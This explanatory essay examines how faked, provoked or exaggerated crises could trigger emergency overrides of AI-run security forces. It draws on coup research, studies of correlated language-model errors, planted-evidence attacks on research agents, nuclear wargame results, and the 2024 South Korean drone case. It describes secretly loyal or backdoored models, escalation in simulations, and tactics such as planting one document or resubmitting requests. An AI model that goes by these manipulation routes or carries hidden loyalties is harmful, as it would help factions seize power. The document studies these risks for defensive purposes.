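# Manufactured crises as triggers for emergency override of automated security forces

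## Emergency overrides and the problem of the false crisis

An automated security force is a police, guard or military unit in which AI-controlled machines carry out most of the use of force. Such a force could make a coup easier, because a leader who wanted to seize power would no longer need soldiers willing to help. One possible safeguard is to let the machines act only when several independently built AI systems all approve. But if one of those systems broke down during a real attack, the rule could leave a country undefended, so its designers would probably add an emergency override. A faction (a small group inside or near the state that wants control of the force for its own ends) could then escape the rule by manufacturing a crisis, which means faking an emergency, provoking one, or exaggerating a small one.

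No government has publicly described a security force that uses this kind of rule. The evidence on how such a rule might fail comes from related cases: attacks that governments staged or misreported, false alarms in nuclear command, tests of AI models on false evidence, and existing emergency clauses in law, military policy and software.

### Soldiers who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A coup needs few active participants, but the rest of the security forces must stand aside. According to figures cited in the report, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

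In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the report's lead author drew on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coup plotters exploit soldiers' expectations. Soldiers dread fighting their own side, so each of them wants to end up with the winner. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement tends to come true. In the United States, these expectations work against a plotter. Service members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who asked them to help with a coup would get little support. Troops can also resist without open mutiny, as they did in Seoul in December 2024, when they carried out martial-law orders slowly and half-heartedly.

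A robot has whatever loyalties its builders gave it. Davidson thinks current American law might allow builders to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions.

Soldiers also know things their commanders did not tell them, because they can see the streets they patrol and phone home. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have much less context by default and to be easier to fool, since people can feed them false accounts of recent events or train them on false claims. Human soldiers can be fooled too, as the plotters' radio broadcast shows. But a soldier who doubts the broadcast can check it against other sources, while a machine may receive only what its operators send it.

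### The agreement rule

An agreement rule requires several independently built AI systems to all approve an action before the force may take it. Suppose a government wants to send armed robots into its capital, where officials report an uprising. Three AI models from different vendors each receive the request, the evidence for the uprising and the relevant law. Each returns "approve" or "refuse", and the robots' weapons stay locked unless all three approve.

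The rule is aimed mainly at what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually advances the interests of one person or a small group. A faction that has corrupted one vendor's model controls one vote of three, which is enough to block a deployment but not to cause one.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson sketched a similar arrangement. Two AI companies train their systems separately, one company's system controls a robot, and the other company's system can shut it down. If one system turns out to be secretly loyal to somebody, that gives little reason to think the other is loyal to the same person and colluding. The second system has a veto rather than a vote, but the arrangement depends on the same independence between vendors.

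Systems from different vendors may be less independent than they appear. Davidson and colleagues warn that a wide range of defence contractors might build on the leading AI project's systems because they could not compete otherwise, and that those systems could pass hidden loyalties or backdoors into everything the contractors made. Later tests show that even models trained separately by different companies make some of the same errors.

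### Why designers would add an override

An override is a power to act in an emergency without satisfying the agreement rule. People would want one because the models may fail to agree even during a real attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three models judges a clear-cut, real attack correctly nine times in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. All three would then approve together only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), leaving the force idle in more than a quarter of real attacks. Requiring only two approvals out of three would raise the figure to 97 percent, but a faction would then have to corrupt only two vendors to get its way.

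Models can also fail to answer at all. A data centre loses power, an enemy jams a radio link, or a model takes four minutes to make a decision that the defenders need in one. Computer scientists have studied unreliable voters like these for decades. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. The generals represent computers, and the traitors are those that malfunction in arbitrary ways. If messages are unsigned, the problem has a solution only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so one traitor among three is enough to defeat them, but unforgeable signatures remove this limit.

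Signatures do not help a computer detect missing messages. Lamport and colleagues point out that it can do so only by waiting for a fixed time and then giving up, and that with unsigned messages it cannot tell a broken line from a broken sender. In their procedure, a lieutenant who receives no order therefore retreats by default.

A security force would also need a default for when a model doesn't respond. Counting silence as refusal would let anyone who can cut off one model stop the force from acting, while counting it as approval would let anyone who can cut off a dissenting model remove its veto. An override avoids the choice by treating silence as refusal in normal conditions and giving somebody the power to set that refusal aside in an emergency.

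Another argument for an override comes from the theory of coups. Davidson suggested in the interview that a plotter might need only about 10 percent of an automated military, provided that the other 90 percent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. An agreement rule could make loyal machines do nothing in the same way. If a faction has removed some machines from the rule's control and corrupted one of the three models, the loyal machines will wait for a third approval that never arrives. Leaving out the override is therefore not necessarily the safe choice. Military planners are also used to emergency exceptions, and United States policy on autonomous weapons already lets officials waive parts of its review process when the military need is urgent.

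How easily a faction could abuse an override depends on its trigger condition and its certifier. The trigger condition is the fact or finding that must hold before anyone can use the override, such as "a foreign armed attack on the capital is under way" or "one model has not answered for sixty seconds". The certifier is the person, body or machine that determines whether the condition is met, such as a defence minister, a panel of judges or a program that reads radar.

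Who certifies an emergency matters at least as much as how the override condition is worded. A lock on a robot's weapons cannot detect an attack directly. It can respond only to a minister's signed message or a sensor's output, so in practice the override depends on what the certifier reports, whether or not there is an attack. If the certifier belongs to a faction that wants the weapons released, the faction can release them without faking a crisis, although it may still want a convincing story for the public and the courts.

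Davidson and colleagues discuss a similar danger when they ask who should interpret the law for AI systems in unclear cases. One option is to train the systems to defer to a committee, much as people defer to a court, but they object that complete deference could allow the committee to stage a coup. Real courts lack that power because the military would probably not support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive. Davidson and colleagues find it more promising to have the AI predict what the committee would decide in good faith, though they admit that this is less well defined. The same reasoning applies to a certifier whose word alone opens the override, because the machines, unlike human troops, could not ignore an absurd declaration of emergency.

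### Agreement is not truth

Suppose all three models are uncorrupted, respond in time, and approve. Their agreement shows that they reached the same conclusion from the information they received. If they all received the same false report, they may all have reasoned correctly and still be wrong about the uprising.

Distributed computing, the study of separate machines that work on a common task, has precise terms for the difference. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists three tests for a solution to an agreement problem. Termination means every working machine eventually reaches a decision. Agreement means they all reach the same one. Validity means the decision matches the order that was sent, if the source of the order is working properly.

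In the generals' story, validity is the condition that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander's order. If the commander is a traitor, the condition no longer applies, and loyal lieutenants need only obey the same order as one another. A commander can therefore tell every lieutenant the same lie without breaking the procedure, and the loyal ones will all act on it. Even a loyal commander may have misjudged the enemy, so validity does not guarantee that his order is based on the truth. Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not bring about a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They also noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their method guarantees only that all the processors use the same value. For a missile defence system, they recommended redundant radars as well as redundant computers.

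A common input is a data source on which several supposedly independent judges all rely, and it limits how much adding judges can improve a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all look at one body of evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it misleads all the jurors. In their model, the majority's reliability rises only as far as the probability that the evidence is not misleading, however many jurors there are.

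Their formula carries over to the three models. Let *e* be the probability that the evidence points to an uprising when there is none, and let *p* be the probability that a model reads the evidence as an ideal observer would. When there is no uprising, the probability that all *n* models approve anyway is

*e* × *p*ⁿ + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The left-hand term covers cases where the evidence is misleading and every model reads it correctly, and the right-hand term covers cases where the evidence is sound and every model misreads it. Suppose again that *p* is 0.9, and that the evidence misleads in one case out of twenty. A single model then approves wrongly 14 percent of the time. If the three models erred independently, all of them would approve wrongly in about 0.3 percent of cases. Because they share their evidence, they all do so in about 3.7 percent of cases, more than ten times as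 often.

Better models do not solve this problem. As *p* approaches 1, the chance that a single model approves wrongly falls from 14 percent to 5 percent, but the chance that all three do so rises from 3.7 percent to 5 percent, because models that read misleading evidence perfectly all make the same mistake. The value of one in twenty for *e* also applies only to evidence that is misleading by accident. A faction that fabricates evidence is trying to push *e* towards 1 on the day it has chosen, and if it succeeds, the three approvals provide very little evidence of an uprising.

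Dietrich and List contrast this with a jury in which each member has a separate item of evidence. Condorcet's result can hold for such a jury, as long as nothing else links the votes. For an agreement rule, both their contrast and the advice about radars suggest that adding a fourth model protects less against a false report than giving each of the existing three its own way of finding out what is happening.

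### Two routes past the rule

A false crisis can defeat the agreement rule by two routes, which differ in whom the faction has to deceive.

On the persuasion route, the faction deceives the models with misleading evidence of an emergency. They judge that the law permits a deployment and approve it. Nobody has broken the rule, and the log shows three proper approvals. The faction has to control or contaminate the sources the models consult, and it fails if even one model finds a contradiction and refuses. It may also supply arguments. Davidson and colleagues suggest that military leaders could use AI to search for legal justifications that human soldiers would never take seriously but that a system trained on the letter of the law might accept.

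On the bypass route, the faction activates the override, and the models' votes no longer count, even if all three refused. The faction has to satisfy only the certifier, which may be one official or one sensor. If the trigger condition is a foreign attack, the faction has to fake one. An outage may be much easier to arrange, and it is enough when the condition is the failure of a model.

The routes converge when the certifier and the models rely on the same input. A single false intelligence report may then mislead the models and, if one of them refuses, also mislead the minister who can overrule it.

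There are four ways to manufacture a crisis. Forged data are records of something that did not happen, such as an invented sensor reading or a fabricated image. A staged incident is an attack that one side carries out and blames on another. A provoked incident is a real hostile act that the faction deliberately induced an opponent to commit. An exaggerated threat is a real but limited danger reported as grave enough to meet the trigger condition.

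Separate sensors are most useful against forged data, since a forger has to make all of them match. They are of little use against a provoked incident, because the opponent really did open fire and every accurate sensor will record it.

### What Forethought proposed

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Davidson and colleagues in April 2025, is about AI systems much more capable than those of the time, particularly systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as strategic planning and hacking. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and distribute control so that no single person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Important uses would need approval from several officials, possibly with a judicial veto. The report's candidate rules for military AI also cover off-switches and limits on domestic use.

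The closest they come to proposing a vote among models is the idea that AI systems might monitor each other. The agreement rule described above goes further than their recommendations by moving the requirement for several approvals from officials to machines.

The report also contains a short story about a manufactured crisis. A head of state centralises AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gains exclusive access to a very capable AI workforce. He uses it to win elections, monitor the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He also has it carry out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attack is attributed to a foreign power and justifies his use of emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition. Davidson and colleagues label this fictional scenario illustrative, and it is not evidence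 of how likely such events are.

The story does show how awkward a staged incident would be for anyone who has to approve emergency measures. The cyberattack is real, so separate sensors would all confirm whatever damage it did. Only the attribution is false, and attributing a cyberattack may rest on the judgement of a few specialists with access to secret evidence. Three models that received the same attribution report would have good reason to approve the measures, and so would three officials and a judge if they had only that report to go on.

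A crisis can also lead governments to deploy automated forces before any agreement rule is in place. Davidson and colleagues expect war, or the threat of it, to push governments into deploying military AI hastily and with weak safeguards. They also expect pandemics, natural disasters and political instability to tempt heads of state to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight. A faction in that position would not need an override, because the machines would have entered service without an agreement rule.

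## Tests of whether separate AI models catch the same false evidence

### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

Engineers relied on agreement between separately written programs long before language models existed. In a method called N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Swedish State Railways ran two such programs around Gothenburg and turned its signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The method helps only if programmers working separately make different mistakes, so that two versions rarely fail on the same input.

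Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Once every version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

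Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the specification required a check on whether three radar points lay on a straight line. More than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

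These joint failures occurred even though the programs received accurate data and nobody was trying to mislead them. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, and all but one of those outputs were intermediate steps towards the launch decision. They also cautioned that the finding might not extend to other programs. Proponents of N-version programming still criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method has recently attracted new experiments because language models make extra versions cheap to write.

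*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently when the system must almost never fail. A rule requiring AI models to agree would face the same difficulty. To show that three models jointly approve fewer than one false crisis in a million, a government would have to invent millions of convincing false crises and run the models on all of them.

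### Shared mistakes in language models

The judges in an agreement rule would probably be language models, which can read a report and reason about it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The study left out correct answers because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right.

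Kim and colleagues measured how often two AI models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Errors also correlated when 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

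On the Stanford data, buying models from different companies reduced the overlap in errors by only about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy mattered less than a shared company or base architecture. A shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8, while a standard deviation of accuracy added between 1 and 2.

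A vendor's name is also a poor guide to where a model came from. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A government that bought both would get something close to a single independent judgment. It could find this out only by comparing the models' errors before relying on them.

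Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap with a score that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A simplified version of the similarity score records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agreed on 91 percent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity would be 0.5. The full score also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

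Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models more diverse. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and it does not establish why the overlap grows. The trend still complicates the design of an agreement rule, because a government would want the most capable models available.

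When a crisis is false, the only wrong answer is to approve the override, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. The important measure is how often they are wrong about the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven model families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

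A standard statistical formula converts a correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* models with an average correlation of *φ*, it is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes, and three count as about 1.7. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. The same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, so people made more varied mistakes than the models.

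The nine models Kohli tested all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. They were wrong on 29 of those, an accuracy of 90.9 percent. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous answers. However, the items were hard, and Kohli deliberately included many on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

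Models that interpret pictures also tend to make the same errors as each other, which matters if the evidence for an uprising is a photograph. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 of these models and found that together they had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. Their errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families.

### What shared errors do to three approvals

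Suppose three models each wrongly approve 10 percent of false crises. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.1 percent of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each model's errors instead come from false reports that mislead all three, then all three approve about 5 percent of false crises, fifty times as many as when the errors are independent. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each approves 10 percent of false crises in both cases.

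The assumption that half of the errors are shared is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47 between any two of the models. That falls between two measured values. Kohli measured 0.39 across the panel, and *Hidden Clones* found 0.53 between families. Both figures come from ordinary test questions, not ones designed to deceive the models.

Requiring unanimity still does better than taking a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If a deployment requires unanimity, one correct refusal is enough to stop it, even when a majority vote would have overruled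 that refusal.

Requiring all the models to agree can stall the response to a real emergency, which is the problem that makes an override attractive. Such stalls could be common, since Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on less than a third of the items.

### When someone plants the evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (2026) measured how often models recognised realistic misinformation as false, with and without fabricated evidence to support it. GPT-5 did so 96 percent of the time without the fabricated evidence, 64 percent with it, and 59 percent after a second round. An older OpenAI model and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family ended up between 52 and 59 percent. If three models each accepted 40 percent of such claims and their errors were unrelated, all three would accept the same claim about 6 percent of the time. Correlated errors would raise that figure.

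A model that judges an emergency might go beyond a single claim and search for documents, compare them and write up a conclusion, as commercial "deep research" agents do. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 100 research tasks in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* For each task, they wrote a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it in the style of a credible source, and slipped these into the agents' search results. Earlier studies had shown that misleading text can override a model's stored knowledge when it answers short questions. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether a longer investigation would correct the error.

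Without planted documents, none of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7 percent did across the systems tested. Further documents added little, and documents low in the search results misled the agents almost as often as those at the top. This suggests that a faction might need to plant only one plausible document where the model would find it.

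Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five language models with web access check the documents, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The models' unanimity on the planted documents is therefore a result of the selection. Three of the five models also powered the research agents. A model could identify a document as false when its only task was to check it, but still rely on the same document while researching a wider question.

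An agreement rule could exploit this by making the question of whether a report is genuine a separate task from deciding whether the force should deploy. Zhu and colleagues tried two defences along these lines. They instructed agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until other sources confirmed it, and had another agent check the finished report claim by claim. Each defence reduced the number of false conclusions, but even the two together did not eliminate them. The checkers could also use the public record, which contradicted the planted claims or showed that the things they described did not exist. In a real crisis, a secret report on something that happened an hour ago may have no public record to check it against.

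A model that accepts a falsehood does not always act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) put false documents into the training data of eight models rather than into their search results. When asked directly, the models gave the planted answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. But in a card game where the right choice depended on the same facts, choices based on the planted falsehoods were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than in models trained on true documents. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that an inspector who quizzes a model on facts may learn little about what it will approve.

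Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models still produced claims that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number. Misleading wording had this effect even when the posts gave a count of only 24. If planted reports work the same way, correcting the casualty figures in an exaggerated account of a riot might not remove the impression the account left.

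### Whether models correct each other in debate

If one model accepts a false report, discussion with other models might correct the error. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* with debates among three AI agents, giving a false passage to one, two or all three of them. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that had seen the same passages but could not communicate. The questions covered common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement. When an agent answered alone, reading a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and the drop was similar whether the passage was written as a rumour, propaganda or a plain statement.

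Debate was no better than voting when only one of the three agents had read the false passage. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 points, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas a vote would have overruled it. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate usually did better than voting, by up to 24 points, though one of the three models tested still did worse in debate on the common-sense questions.

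Debate usually helped when all three agents had read the same falsehood, which is the most relevant case for a manufactured crisis. To get that benefit without the risk of a model being talked out of a refusal, a designer could collect the models' votes separately and hold a debate only if all of them approve. The debate could then still lead to a refusal.

A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points in debates that ended with a vote, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. All three agents in each debate were copies of the same model, so the experiment does not show whether models from different vendors would be better at catching each other's mistakes.

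### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two 2024 studies in which language models played national leaders in invented conflicts. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

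In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games between rival nuclear powers, facing one another and copies of themselves. On each of the 329 turns, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

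Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a random "accident" built into the game escalated an already extreme choice to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result still matters for manufactured crises, because a faction has good reason to add a deadline to its story, leaving the models less time to check it.

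*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of games. The models recommended a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios and variations on them, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. This share rose for three of the eight models when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. A faction writing a deployment request could easily include such sentences.

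The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers matched on just 43 percent of the questions. An agreement rule would therefore need a limit on repeated requests. If a model approved a request one time in five, someone who submitted it five times would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one approval.

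*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of the prompt in a game about a fictional resource, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons but answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game.

That sensitivity makes it hard to infer from a simulation how a fielded system would behave. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", since they had fictional states and rules for winning, and the players were told to win. A model whose agreement was required for a deployment would have to decide whether the evidence and the law justified it, and could refuse without losing a game. The simulated crises were also real within their fictional worlds, so no player could have exposed one as a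 fake. A closer test would give models from several vendors the same fabricated emergency, let each investigate it, and count how often they all approved a deployment.

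## South Korea, 2024: drones sent to provoke an attack

Two South Korean courts have found that Yoon Suk Yeol, as president, approved drone flights to Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, in the hope of provoking an attack that would justify declaring martial law. Yoon, a conservative, took office in May 2022 and faced a National Assembly that his opponents controlled. The South Korean military began the flights in October 2024, and on 3 December Yoon declared martial law, which lasted about six hours. He denies the courts' account and plans to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the convictions are not final.

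Ministers, generals and legislators, rather than an AI system, had to judge this crisis, and the trials have revealed much of what they knew and how they acted.

### Who could declare martial law and who could end it

Article 77 of the constitution lets the president declare martial law in wartime, in an armed conflict or in a comparable national emergency (박 2026, *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다*). Outsiders can usually tell whether a war is under way, but whether another emergency is comparable to war is a matter of judgement. The constitution initially leaves it to the president to decide whether this trigger condition is met, although the president is also the one who gains the powers.

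The procedure for declaring martial law includes a Cabinet meeting, but the meeting did not stop Yoon. Prosecutors later accused the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, of trying to get the decree through the Cabinet to give it "procedural legitimacy", according to PBS's *South Korean prosecutors indict ex prime minister Han*. They also described him as the highest official who could have blocked the plan. Han says he told Yoon he opposed the plan.

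The National Assembly has more power than the Cabinet, but only after the president declares martial law. If the Assembly votes to end martial law, the government has to lift it. A president can therefore begin military rule alone, but to continue it against a hostile majority he has to prevent the legislators from voting.

### How the drone operation began

Special counsel Cho Eun-suk, who led the investigation, dated Yoon's decision to impose martial law to November 2022. The indictment papers, described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon decided to impose martial law as early as November 2022* (2025), cite a dinner at which Yoon told a party colleague, "I have emergency powers, and I will sweep everything away." They also cite a notebook in which Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence chief, allegedly began sketching plans for martial law in October 2023, including a list of people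 to round up.

The courts in the drone case convicted Yoon without relying on such an early date. The trial court excluded evidence related to Noh's notebook, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026). The appeal court found that concrete preparations had begun by about September 2024, when Kim Yong-hyun became defence minister. That was still before the first flight to Pyongyang, which is what matters in deciding whether the flights served the plan.

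Kim was one of Yoon's closest allies and had run his security service. According to the indictment, Yoon made him minister after his predecessor objected to involving the military in politics. Kim had been following the drone programme before he had any authority over it. He was still a civilian in May 2024, when the head of the Drone Operations Command, Kim Yong-dae, reported test flights to him.

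The drones dropped leaflets that described the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, as "only interested in filling his own belly". The first flights were on 3, 8 and 10 October 2024, according to JoongAng, whose reporters worked from the indictment papers. The Straits Times' *Trial begins for former South Korean president Yoon over Pyongyang drone allegations*, a reprint from the Korea Herald, gives 3, 6 and 9 October, but JoongAng's dates are probably more reliable because of their source. Between 31 October and 19 November, the military sent a second series of drones to politically and militarily sensitive areas elsewhere in North Korea, including Wonsan, Kaesong and Nampo. Prosecutors counted more than ten drones in all, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*.

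### Around the chain of command

Asia News Network's *From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine’s death* reported that some military witnesses said Yoon had ordered the operation directly, bypassing the Defence Ministry and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DW's *Did South Korea's ex-leader try to goad North into conflict?* reported that investigators also obtained a recording in which a senior drone officer said his commander had received the order from "V", a military term for the sitting president.

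The drone commander's side disputes this. He says that in June and July 2024 he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Kim Myung-soo, and then the previous defence minister about the operation, as Financial News (2026) reported. If he is right, the Joint Chiefs knew of the plan months before the first flight.

They certainly knew by September, because the new defence minister asked them to carry it out. According to the special counsel, Lee Seung-oh, their head of operations, replied that the situation did not call for it. The Joint Chiefs objected again in October, after news that a drone had crashed near Pyongyang, but the minister ordered more flights. The trial court also found that he had skipped the usual consultation with the standing committee of the National Security Council, according to Dong-Ilbo's *법원 “北 오물풍선 안보낼때 평양에 드론, 도발 대응 아니다* (2026).

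OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다* reports a further instruction described by the appeal court. The minister told the head of operations that the next time North Korea sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border, he should report at once that military action was necessary, without informing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The minister would then have received a professional military assessment whose conclusion he had dictated in advance. Anyone else who relied on that assessment, whether a Cabinet member or an AI model, could not have told from the document itself that the minister had dictated its conclusion.

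The officers' reluctance may have mattered a great deal. The trial court thought the minister might have ordered more flights if the Joint Chiefs had not suspected his motives and stalled, and that these flights might have led to an armed clash. Nobody can test that view. The chairman's record is mixed. Asia Business Daily's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* reported that he told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the military had not tried to provoke the North. The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026) reported that the special counsel indicted him in July 2026 over his alleged part in the martial-law declaration.

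### The memos

Much of the evidence about the purpose of the drone flights comes from the phone of Yeo In-hyung, who headed the Defence Counterintelligence Command. In one memo he wrote that they had to seize a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" and that to do so "we must either create instability or exploit instability when it arises." On its own, this sentence could mean that he planned only to wait for instability and exploit it.

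One of the more specific notes mentions targets that would force North Korea to respond to avoid losing face, and another considers military talks before and after "the clash", according to Financial News (2025). In November Yeo wrote that the military and the police would have to work together from the outset. On 9 November he listed people to arrest, including the then opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung. The appeal court concluded from the memos that the planners meant the drones to draw a North Korean response and create military tension.

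### The balloon defence

North Korea had flown thousands of balloons carrying rubbish into the South during 2024, and Yoon's lawyers argued that the drones were a legitimate act of self-defence with no connection to martial law. *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north* (Vaid, 2026) reported that they also said Yoon had neither ordered the flights nor approved them afterwards. The two claims are compatible, since a president could defend an operation that his minister had launched without telling him, but both courts found that Yoon had approved the flights.

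The trial judges doubted that the flights were a response to North Korea's balloons. North Korea sent no balloons between 25 October and 17 November, yet the second series of flights began on 31 October. The judges found it hard to see why the minister would use stronger means when no balloons were coming. They inferred that he pressed on because North Korea had stopped its provocations, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *윤석열 ‘징역 30년’ 중형 선고 이유 보니···“정치적 목적으로 무인기 보내 국민 배반* reported.

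The dates alone are not conclusive, because a general might keep up pressure during a lull to discourage the next round, and could even claim that the lull proved the pressure was working. That defence is harder to believe given the memos and the Joint Chiefs' objections. The appeal court also found that neither North Korea's conduct nor the damage it caused had changed enough after the minister took office to explain a change of policy.

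### An attack that never came

On 11 October, North Korea's foreign ministry announced that drones had entered Pyongyang at night and dropped leaflets over the ruling party's headquarters. State media published photographs. About an hour later, North Korea resumed sending balloons. It also ordered artillery units near the border to prepare to fire, according to Dong-Ilbo's *尹锡悦因“无人机平壤行动”一审获刑30年……还以为“不惜武力冲突”只是说说而已* (2026). North Korea threatened retaliation, and on 14 October the leader's sister, Kim Yo Jong, publicly blamed the South Korean military.

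The South Korean government did not acknowledge the flights. The defence minister issued a vague denial, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the accusation. Tensions rose, but North Korea did not attack.

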